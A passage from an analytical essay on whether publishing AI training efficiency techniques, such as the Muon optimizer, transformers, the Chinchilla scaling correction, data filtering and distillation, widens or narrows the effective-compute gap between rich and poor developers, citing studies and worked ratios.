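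The results on tests of ability were less uniform. On the larger model, Muon with a 50-million-token batch averaged 63.5% on coding, compared with 59.0% for AdamW at half that batch size. But AdamW did better in mathematics, averaging 84.0% to Muon's 80.8%. Khona and colleagues did not adjust AdamW's averaging constants for the larger batches. Those constants determine how many recent steps AdamW averages over, so if they stay fixed, doubling the batch doubles the amount of text in the average. Better constants might recover some of AdamW's lost performance, so the experiment may exaggerate Muon's advantage at these batch sizes.

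A large batch is more practical in a mixture-of-experts model than its size suggests. In the 72-billion-parameter model, each token goes to 6 of 512 experts (sub-networks), so the average expert receives only about 590,000 tokens from a batch of 50 million. The difficulty is in the layers that process every token. If Muon works well on those layers, a developer can increase the batch much further.

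At the other extreme, Muon seems to do poorly with very small batches. According to Wen and colleagues, Semenov and colleagues found in a rival benchmark that two other optimizers beat Muon with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, since Muon beat one of those optimizers in their own tests, which used batches of at least 400,000 tokens.

Batch size may also explain part of the spread among the four estimates. Qiu and colleagues used about 120,000 tokens per batch and found a 1.4-fold saving, which they expect to be a lower bound because their batches were small. Hägele and colleagues used about 520,000 tokens and found a 1.55-fold saving, and Moonshot used about 2.1 million for its largest model and found a 1.9-fold saving. Wen and colleagues' figures don't fit this pattern, and the studies differ in many other ways, so the evidence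 is only suggestive.

### The cost of tuning

Developers with small budgets may also find Muon harder to tune. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how a developer would do if it tested only some of their 23 combinations of settings, chosen at random. With one combination, its average loss over a run would be 13.7% worse than the best available for Muon, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With five, the gaps fall to 1.7% and 0.4%, and with ten to 0.7% and 0.1%. These figures depend on which combinations the researchers included, and the gaps would have been smaller with fewer extreme learning rates.

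Even the developers with the most compute can't run a search like this on their largest models. Essential AI trained a 3.7-billion-parameter model for 100 hours on 128 chips, so testing eight learning rates with eight decay settings at that size would have taken about 820,000 chip-hours. Essential AI instead searched on small models, testing fewer combinations as the models grew, and used a formula to transfer the settings. Any developer can do the same, but the search takes up a larger share of a small compute budget. A search of 10²² FLOP uses 1% of a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.1% of one ten times as large.

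Published settings and formulas reduce this disadvantage, because a developer can start from them and avoid most of the bad combinations that a random draw would include. Qiu and colleagues found Muon the easiest to tune and scale of the matrix-based optimizers they tested. But their experiments also showed that a developer who copies the wrong scaling rule can lose most of the saving. A developer with little money for trial runs is less likely to notice the mistake.

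### Beyond the tested range

For models of ordinary research size, Muon's saving in arithmetic appears to be about the same at every scale. Qiu and colleagues found this for training budgets from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a roughly 50-fold range, and Hägele and colleagues found it in models with a different design. The premise that a technique multiplies everyone's compute equally is therefore a good approximation for Muon in this range, if developers scale its settings correctly.

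Even if Muon's saving varies as much as Wen and colleagues believe, the variation would only moderately change the balance between developers. Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as another. If Muon multiplies the smaller developer's effective compute by 1.4 and the larger one's by 1.1, the ratio between them falls from 10 to 7.9. If the two multipliers are swapped, the ratio rises to 12.7.

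There is much less evidence at the compute budgets that matter most in competition between companies. The largest run behind the four estimates was Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model, trained on 193 billion tokens with about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Khona and colleagues found that Muon generally did better than AdamW in their largest runs, which used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, but they didn't calculate a multiplier. No controlled public comparison appears to exist above that level. Microsoft used about 800 times that much compute to train MAI-Base-2 with Muon.

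Small-scale results can't fill this gap. If AdamW's loss follows A₁/C^α₁ and Muon's follows A₂/C^α₂, then Muon's multiplier at compute C is

(A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

Muon's saving is the same at every compute budget only if the exponents α₁ and α₂ are equal. Hägele and colleagues found that both were about 0.05, in runs of at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose Muon's multiplier is 1.55 at that budget and AdamW's exponent is exactly 0.050. Muon's exponent could be 0.048 or 0.052 and still round to 0.05. At the scale of MAI-Base-2, an exponent of 0.048 would lower the multiplier to 0.95, making AdamW slightly better, while 0.052 would raise it to 2.5.

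Muon may also need changes in very large models. Newton-Schulz iteration doesn't fully strengthen the weakest directions in a matrix, and Khona and colleagues expect larger matrices to have more of these. They used 16 steps instead of the usual five. In a test on another 30-billion-parameter model, exact orthogonalization gave a slightly lower loss than the Newton-Schulz approximation. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), DeepSeek used a more accurate ten-step version for DeepSeek-V4. Extra steps add little to the training compute when batches are large, so a loss of accuracy should be easy to correct.

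Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 with Muon and used it again for GLM-5. This is some indirect evidence that the saving holds for large models, because the company had strong reasons not to waste scarce compute. But a successful run with Muon doesn't measure how much compute AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss. To find out, a developer would have to train a second model of similar size with AdamW, which would cost millions of dollars.

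## Techniques whose saving grows with the training budget

Muon's saving seems to be about the same at every budget where researchers have measured it. Some other techniques save a larger proportion of the compute as the budget grows, and these widen the gap in effective compute even if everyone adopts them. To describe such a technique, let its multiplier depend on the developer's training compute C:

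m(C) = kC^g

The constant k sets the overall size of the saving, and g sets how quickly the saving rises with the budget. Effective compute is then kC^(1+g). If the richer developer has R times as much compute as the poorer one, the ratio of their effective compute is

k(RC)^(1+g) / kC^(1+g) = R^(1+g)

Because k cancels out, the overall size of the saving doesn't affect the ratio. A ten-fold gap becomes 12.6-fold if g is 0.1, and 8.9-fold if g is −0.05. Wider gaps change more. For the same values of g, a hundred-fold gap becomes 158-fold or 79-fold.

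A technique with a positive g may be useless at small budgets. Suppose g is 0.1 and the multiplier is 2 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The multiplier is then 2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only about 1 at 10²¹, and below that the technique needs more compute than the old method. A developer with a budget that small would keep the old method, and the gap between it and a large developer would widen by the large developer's full multiplier.

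### From LSTMs to transformers

The best evidence for techniques of this kind comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. A 2024 statistical study led by Anson Ho had estimated that better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the papers about "meek" models, tried to find out which methods were responsible.

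The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a model at a time to measure its contribution. They used a model with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalization from after each layer to before it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range. A newer way of encoding the order of the tokens gave a 1.44-fold saving. Other changes, except the choice of optimizer, saved less than 1.2-fold.

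The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings from four of the changes gives a 3.55-fold saving, but together they produced a 1.33-fold saving. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design are suited to one another, so an old part does worse in a new model than in its original one.

Together, the tested changes made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as a pre-2017 design. Adding published estimates for the gains from mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenization brought the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is almost 300 times as large.

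To see whether the missing gains appear at larger scale, the researchers compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention to access earlier tokens directly. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each budget.

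| Design | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

A larger exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

If a new method changes the exponent from α₁ to α₂, then 1 + g equals α₂/α₁. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, this is 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. If two developers with a ten-fold difference in compute both make the switch, their gap grows from ten-fold to 24-fold, measured by the compute that LSTMs would need to match their models.

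Transformer compute is a more informative unit than LSTM compute, since nobody now competes with LSTMs. Two LSTM developers with a ten-fold difference in compute would have been as far apart as two transformer developers with a 5.2-fold difference. Switching both LSTM developers to transformers would widen the gap between them from 0.28 to 0.39 on Ho and colleagues' combined capability index, assuming that the index depends only on loss. The difference in loss would shrink, however, from 0.22 to 0.19 for budgets of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, because both developers' models improve so much.

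### A correction worth more to large developers

The other large gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published the rule in 2020, and it put most of any extra compute into the model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, in work named after their model Chinchilla, that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate.

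Gundlach and colleagues took DeepMind's formula for loss as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. With 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives about 40 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The correction is worth the following multipliers at different budgets:

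| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Anyone can apply the correction for free, but by this calculation it widens a ten-fold gap between budgets of 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP to 24-fold. The real effect was probably smaller. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and a developer about to use 10²⁴ FLOP had good reason to check the rule first.

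### Who gained from past progress

To estimate total progress by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their scaling laws to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model that year. The move to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and scale-invariant changes 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two gains, which depend on scale, made up 88% of the total.

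At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the total gain from better methods was only about 20-fold. They estimate that hardware improved about 32-fold over a decade, so a developer with that budget would have gained more from cheaper chips. They conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

The contrast between 20-fold and 3,360-fold savings exaggerates the difference between real competitors, because even a student has a budget much larger than 10¹⁶ operations, which a single H100 can perform in under a minute. Averaged between the two budgets, the saving rises about 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. This average is a better guide to how past techniques affected two companies whose budgets differ by a factor of ten. Its direction matches Mertens and colleagues' finding that shared progress was faster among models trained with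 more compute.

This history also doesn't show that the next technique will favor large developers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to grow more efficient by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant two-fold advantage, assuming that mixture-of-experts designs save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Most developers already use transformers, so someone deciding whether to publish a technique today should ask how its saving over current methods changes with the training budget.

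The saving from a better optimizer seems not to depend on scale. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needed 1.67 times as many operations as AdamW, and the two had nearly the same scaling exponent. This agrees with the steady savings that most studies found for Muon. But SGD was less stable, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers with SGD when each batch held more than 128 sequences. Large clusters need large batches, so a developer with many chips would gain more from AdamW than the 1.67-fold saving in operations suggests.

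### Extending small experiments to large budgets

The largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of thumb. The 3,360-fold estimate is for a budget about 65,000 times as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that scale-dependent techniques matter but calls such a long extrapolation heroic, because the relationship between savings and scale could change at larger scales.

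The total is very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they left the rest of the formula unchanged. The narrower range is more credible because the wider one also changes the losses at budgets they had tested. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave the total as 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

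The effect on the ratio between developers is less sensitive to an error in the LSTM's exponent. If such an error made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, a ten-fold gap would become 18-fold or 34-fold instead of 24-fold. The conclusion would reverse only if the LSTM scaled at least as well as the transformer.

That could happen only if the LSTMs were badly tuned, especially the larger ones. The researchers followed a well-regarded 2017 recipe, used a single layer because two did worse, and admit that more extensive tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. They also traced each of the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformers could learn from sequences of 128. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs, but studies from 2017 and 2022 found that a model's design hardly affects the exponent.

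Small differences in exponents can also matter. Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made to transformers since 2017 as scale-invariant because the exponents are close, at 0.093 with the improvements and 0.089 without them. Taken literally, those exponents would turn a ten-fold compute gap into an effective 11-fold one, and the saving would almost double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. The experiments are too small to show whether the difference in exponents is real.

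Even agreement with the 22,000-fold estimate would be weak support, because that estimate is doubtful. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, shows that comparing models from different years can give the wrong rate of progress if developers with better methods also tend to use more data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this could lower the estimate about ten-fold, and their own total would then exceed the corrected estimate.

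### Compute-dependent techniques and the dispute over them

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known techniques by how their benefits change with scale. They call a technique compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all at a small training budget but a lot at a large one, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. Among the compute-dependent techniques, they estimated from published results a saving of 20-fold to 50-fold for the transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models. The compute-independent techniques saved less than two-fold each.

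Researchers disagree about whether the saving from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant saving of about two-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found the saving rises with compute. Their estimates are also much higher, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the saving, but if it does rise with compute, the 88% share for scale-dependent changes is too low.

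Multi-query attention is the most contested example. When a transformer generates text, it stores keys and values for every earlier token, and each attention head normally has its own set. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, so a model with 32 heads stores a thirty-second as much. In the original 2019 test, this cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 but barely changed training time. Sanderson and colleagues class the technique as compute-dependent because memory becomes a bigger problem as models and texts get longer.

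They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Multi-query attention had a multiplier of 0.67 on the smaller model and 0.93 on the larger one, where a figure below 1 means that the technique wasted compute. For sparse attention, which lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones, the figures were 0.52 and 0.96. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, argues in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that such techniques give large laboratories a research advantage, because only those laboratories can test methods that look unpromising at small scale.

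A commenter on Josephson's article raised two objections. First, multi-query attention is meant to make models more efficient to run, but the experiment measured only training, so its result is weak evidence of the technique's real benefit, which is also easy to predict from the memory saved. Second, researchers first demonstrated the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention with runs of only about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The commenter argued that discovery depends on whether researchers can predict a large benefit from small experiments, and that a saving that grows in a regular way may be quite predictable.

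Both objections are sound, and the experiments have other problems. Three compute-independent techniques gave a combined saving of 3.5-fold on the smaller model but only 1.8-fold on the larger one, although by definition they should help about equally at both sizes. The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. On the larger model, it reached a loss of 3.42, well below the unmodified model's 3.54, so by the method that Sanderson and colleagues describe, its multiplier should be above one, not 0.96. Even without these problems, two model sizes that differ only about twofold could show little about scale.

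The objection about discovery also doesn't change who gains most from publication. If small experiments can reveal a technique whose saving grows with scale, a university group may well find and publish it, but the companies with the largest budgets will still get the largest multiplier from it.

Start-ups can benefit from these techniques too, and a technique with a positive g favors a richer developer only if that developer uses it. DeepSeek trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which didn't use that design, took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. The technique already saved a lot of compute at DeepSeek's scale, and the company gained on a much richer rival.

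### Better data may favor small budgets

Most of these comparisons keep the training data fixed, but data may have contributed more than model design. In experiments published in September 2026, researchers combined public model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 and included the optimizer, model design and training settings. The researchers compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests.

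At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency about 15-fold over the period, or about 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold, so the gains seem to overlap, as they did in the ablations.

The researchers expect filtering to help less at larger scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from having useless text filtered out, while a large model has the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to be trained on the same material dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective collection. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small budgets, but the benefit fell as compute grew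 until it was best not to filter at all.

Improvements to model recipes may instead save more as the training budget grows. Many of them keep training stable or use memory efficiently when models, texts and clusters get very large. They save little compute in a small run, but a very large run may fail without them. In the formula, g would be negative for better filtering and positive for many recipe improvements. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment at budgets large enough to confirm either.

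If filtering does have a negative g, publishing a well-filtered collection of text helps small developers more than large ones. Suppose the collection multiplies a smaller developer's effective compute by 1.5 but doesn't help a developer with ten times the compute. The gap in effective compute then falls from 10-fold to 6.7-fold. This benefit is limited to data that developers share, and much of the best data is private or reaches other companies only through distillation.

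Data may also explain recent progress better than scale-dependent techniques do. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Techniques whose advantage depends on growing budgets can't easily explain that improvement.

### Were researchers looking only for large-scale techniques?

Past techniques may have favored large budgets because leading companies, which were increasing their training compute several-fold a year, wanted methods that would work in the next, larger run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company that is scaling up will drop such methods, even if they would have been useful to a university. The well-known techniques would then mostly be those with a zero or positive g.

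Some techniques also become easier to find as budgets grow. Forethought describes progress as drawing from a series of pools of methods that become available as compute grows. A new method has to beat a well-tuned old one, and a 1.2-fold advantage is easy to miss or to mistake for better tuning. If the advantage grows to 20-fold at a larger budget, even a poor implementation will beat the old method. The Chinchilla correction fits this account. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers didn't find Kaplan's error until 2022 partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

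This explains why known techniques might favor large budgets, but the effect is still real. The transformer's saving over the LSTM would grow with scale regardless of what its inventors had been looking for, and large developers gained more from it. The argument does change the forecast, because research with different aims could produce a different mix of techniques.

Work aimed at small budgets has produced large savings. The open project nanochat matches GPT-2 for 1/600 of the original cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from more efficient software. Without the hardware, that is a 100-fold improvement in seven years for a run that costs $73. The breakdown is only a plausible guess, but the size of the gain suggests that small developers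 have benefited far more than the 20-fold estimate implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. It credits all of this to better algorithms, though the similar figure for nanochat includes better hardware.

More research of this kind would narrow the gap only if it produced techniques with a negative g, and each one would narrow it only a little. If a technique with a g of −0.05 doubles the effective compute of a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP, it multiplies that of a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP by 1.78. Cutting a ten-fold gap to five-fold would take six such techniques if their savings multiplied, and more if they overlapped, as savings usually do. Large companies would also use these techniques for their many small experiments and for the small models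 they sell.

Researchers who design techniques for small budgets can't be sure that only small developers will benefit. Muon came out of a competition to train a small model quickly on eight chips, and within a year Moonshot had used it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

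## Who publishes, who can use it, and who would have had it anyway

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon because Muon's inventors had published it and Moonshot had the chips and engineers to make it work at that size. The worked examples so far assume that everyone can use a published technique equally well and that nobody would have had it without publication.

### Secrecy and publication compared

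Suppose a richer developer has 100 units of compute, a poorer one has 10, and a technique doubles the effective compute of anyone who uses it. The table shows the ratio of the two developers' effective compute in four situations.

| Situation | Ratio under secrecy | Ratio after publication |
|---|---|---|
| The richer developer finds the technique | 20 | 10 |
| The poorer developer finds it | 5 | 10 |
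| An outsider finds it, and neither developer had it | 10 | 10 |
| An outsider finds it, and the richer developer was already using it privately | 20 | 10 |

After publication both developers have the technique, so the ratio is 10 in every row. Only the ratio under secrecy varies, so the effect of publishing depends on who would otherwise have had the technique. An outsider such as a university group usually can't tell whether a large company already uses its technique. If the company does, publication halves the ratio, and if neither developer does, the ratio stays the same. Publication by an outsider favors the richer developer if the poorer one had been using the technique privately. It also favors the richer developer if only that developer can use the technique, in which case the ratio rises from 10 to 20.

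If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ratios of 5, 10 and 20 correspond to lags of 8.4, 12 and 15.6 months, so either developer would gain 3.6 months by being the only one to use the technique. The advantage ends when a competitor finds the same technique or hires someone who knows it. If that would have happened within a year anyway, publication changes the lag for at most a year.

AI could shorten the time a technique stays secret by making it easier to rediscover. The start-up Prime Intellect has set AI agents to search for optimizers that beat Muon on a small public benchmark. But Anthropic's Opus kept stopping, and OpenAI's Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. As agents improve, small groups will be able to search this way too, although a company with more chips can run more agents.

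In practice, a developer may already have something similar to the published technique. Suppose the richer developer's private optimizer has a multiplier of a, the poorer one's has a multiplier of b, and the published optimizer has a multiplier of M. A developer can use only one optimizer for a given set of weights, so each picks the best it has. Publication then changes the ratio from

10 × a / b

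to

10 × max(a, M) / max(b, M)

If a is 1.5, b is 1 and M is 2, the ratio falls from 15 to 10. If a is 3 instead, the richer developer's secret optimizer is better than the published method, so that developer has no use for the method, but the ratio still falls from 30 to 15.

### What developers had before Muon

Google researchers had worked on a close relative of Muon for years. *Shampoo* (2018), a paper from Google Brain and Princeton, introduced an optimizer that also keeps a layer's weights in matrix form. For a matrix with gradient G, Shampoo keeps two running totals, L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and changes the weights in proportion to

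L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

If the totals contain only the latest gradient, with G = UΣVᵀ, the result is UΣ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, which equals UVᵀ. Muon approximates this matrix without storing L and R or calculating their roots, so it uses less memory and runs faster on AI chips.

Google's later paper *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* (2020) reported that Shampoo reached the target accuracy on an advertising test in about 31,000 steps, while a well-tuned older method took 64,000. *On the Factory Floor* (2022) reported that Google was using a version of Shampoo in the model that predicts which ads people will click. Shampoo suited that model because training used large batches, which spread the heavy computation of each update over more data. According to lecture slides by Shi and Iwasaki, both Google and Meta have used Shampoo-like methods.

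Those results show that Google had the idea, the experience and the software well before October 2024, when Jordan and Bernstein released Muon, but they don't show which optimizer Google uses for its language models. Meta was still training its Llama models with AdamW that year. Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, so some of them probably had private gains, though not necessarily from the optimizer.

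Muon's publication therefore probably left Meta's relative advantage over a start-up such as Moonshot about the same. It reduced the relative advantage over the start-up of any large company that already had a comparable optimizer. No poorer developer is known to have used something like Muon privately.

Moonshot, a poorer developer, found the weight decay and update scaling changes that made Muon work in large models. If it had kept them secret, it would have had a head start on richer companies, but probably a short one, because weight decay was already a standard part of AdamW and any company testing Muon on large models would have run into the same problem.

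Another improvement came from outside the industry. The original Muon uses the same three coefficients in every Newton-Schulz step. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes how researchers at New York University and the foundation's Flatiron Institute worked out the best coefficients for each step. They published the method, called Polar Express, and Microsoft Research and the leading entrants in the small-model speed contest now use it.

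### What it costs to use a published technique

A developer has to test and tune a new technique before trusting it with an expensive run. If the testing takes F operations out of a total budget of C, the technique's net multiplier is

M × (1 − F/C)

Moonshot's test model, Moonlight, took about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train. If every developer had to repeat a test of that size, a technique that doubles compute efficiency would multiply effective compute by 1.84 for a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP and by 1.98 for one with 10²⁵. The larger developer's advantage in effective compute would rise from 10-fold to 10.8-fold. A developer with 10²³ FLOP would end up with less effective compute than if it had ignored the technique. Testing would reduce these gains less if a developer could spread the compute it used over several training runs, or if it trusted someone else's test.

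Publishing the large-scale test of Muon mattered as much as publishing the idea. The run that set Muon's first speed record used at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training Moonshot's Moonlight model took more than 6,000 times as much. Moonshot's published results were available to all university groups, few of which could have paid for such a test themselves.

The original research behind many techniques took similarly little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The AdamW paper used about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the transformer paper 4 × 10¹⁹. Researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s.

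Among the papers that used a significant amount of compute, however, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. DeepSeek's experiments on a new form of attention took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1. Another nine techniques needed almost no training compute, because most of them reorganize a calculation without changing its result. But some of these are useful only on large clusters, and researchers tested one on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

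Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that checked whether a technique still helped in larger models. Someone adopting a published technique can skip the failures but may have to repeat some of the checks. The totals are therefore better evidence that small groups can discover techniques than that they can adopt them with little compute.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much experimentation followers still do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A follower that could learn everything it needed from others and skip its own experiments could match the size of OpenAI's final runs with about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget, but neither Chinese company is close to doing without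 experiments.

MiniMax's share would still be a considerable advantage if it reflected copying. Each dollar of its research budget bought 2.4 times as much final training as a dollar of OpenAI's, so a ten-fold gap in budgets would become about a four-fold gap in final training. But about 40% of MiniMax's final training compute went to one video model, and without its video models MiniMax's share falls to around 12%. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the video models' experiments from the total. The data cover three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show how much experimentation publication saves other developers.

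Free software has removed much of the engineering work needed to use Muon. Nvidia tested Muon with the design of Kimi K2 on 256 of its GB300 chips and found that training ran only slightly slower than with AdamW. DeepSpeed, a free library for training across many chips, also supports Muon, according to PyTorch. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help, since developers buy more of its chips when they find them easy to use.

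### Innovating, copying and distilling

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways a developer might make up for a ten-fold disadvantage in compute. The developer could find better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Any of the three could bring it closer to the leaders, but only finding better methods could take it past them.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers innovate faster. DeepSeek has produced notable methods, but testing ideas takes compute, and richer companies can also pay more for researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Barnett's list fits this pattern only loosely. Companies produced 29 of the 36 techniques, but universities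 produced the other seven, including AdamW. DeepSeek produced five, though its share is probably inflated because developers tend to cite their own work.

Copying can be fast even when the leader reveals little, because a follower that knows an approach works can focus its effort on it. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute and scored 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute.

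The follower still has to train a new model, which might take three months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader's grows 1.8-fold in that time. Richer developers also read the poorer ones' papers and hire their researchers. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of its announcement. If so, the quickest company to copy OpenAI's breakthrough was another rich one.

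Distillation is different because a model at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. In the strict sense, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to all possible next tokens. Companies more often use the word for training on the teacher's finished answers. The follower collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

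DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. The table compares them on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
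| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA Diamond, so how much compute distillation saves depends heavily on which abilities the follower wants. The distillation used only about 4 billion tokens, which for the largest Qwen model comes to roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the estimate for R1. That figure excludes the far larger amount of compute Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen models.

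Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower several times as efficient across a wide range of abilities, though probably not ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's recipe, so it accounts for at most a six-fold gain there. If the gain from distillation were three-fold, a ten-fold gap in effective compute would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

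Several things limit that gain. Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, and they often recall fewer facts. A leader can keep its best model for itself or for selected customers. A model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well on many kinds of tasks, so the follower still needs compute for reinforcement learning.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that distillation explains most Chinese progress. It points out that most developers distill their own models and one another's, and that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. The number of papers is weak evidence of how a particular model got its abilities. But the argument fits Epoch AI's estimate that distillation explains only part of a ten-fold gap.

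Distillation requires access to a model, but not knowledge of how its developer trained it. A company that keeps an efficiency technique secret but sells access to the resulting model still passes on some of the benefit to competitors that distill from it. So the ratio of 20 in the table of four situations is too high for a follower that can distill from the leader.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

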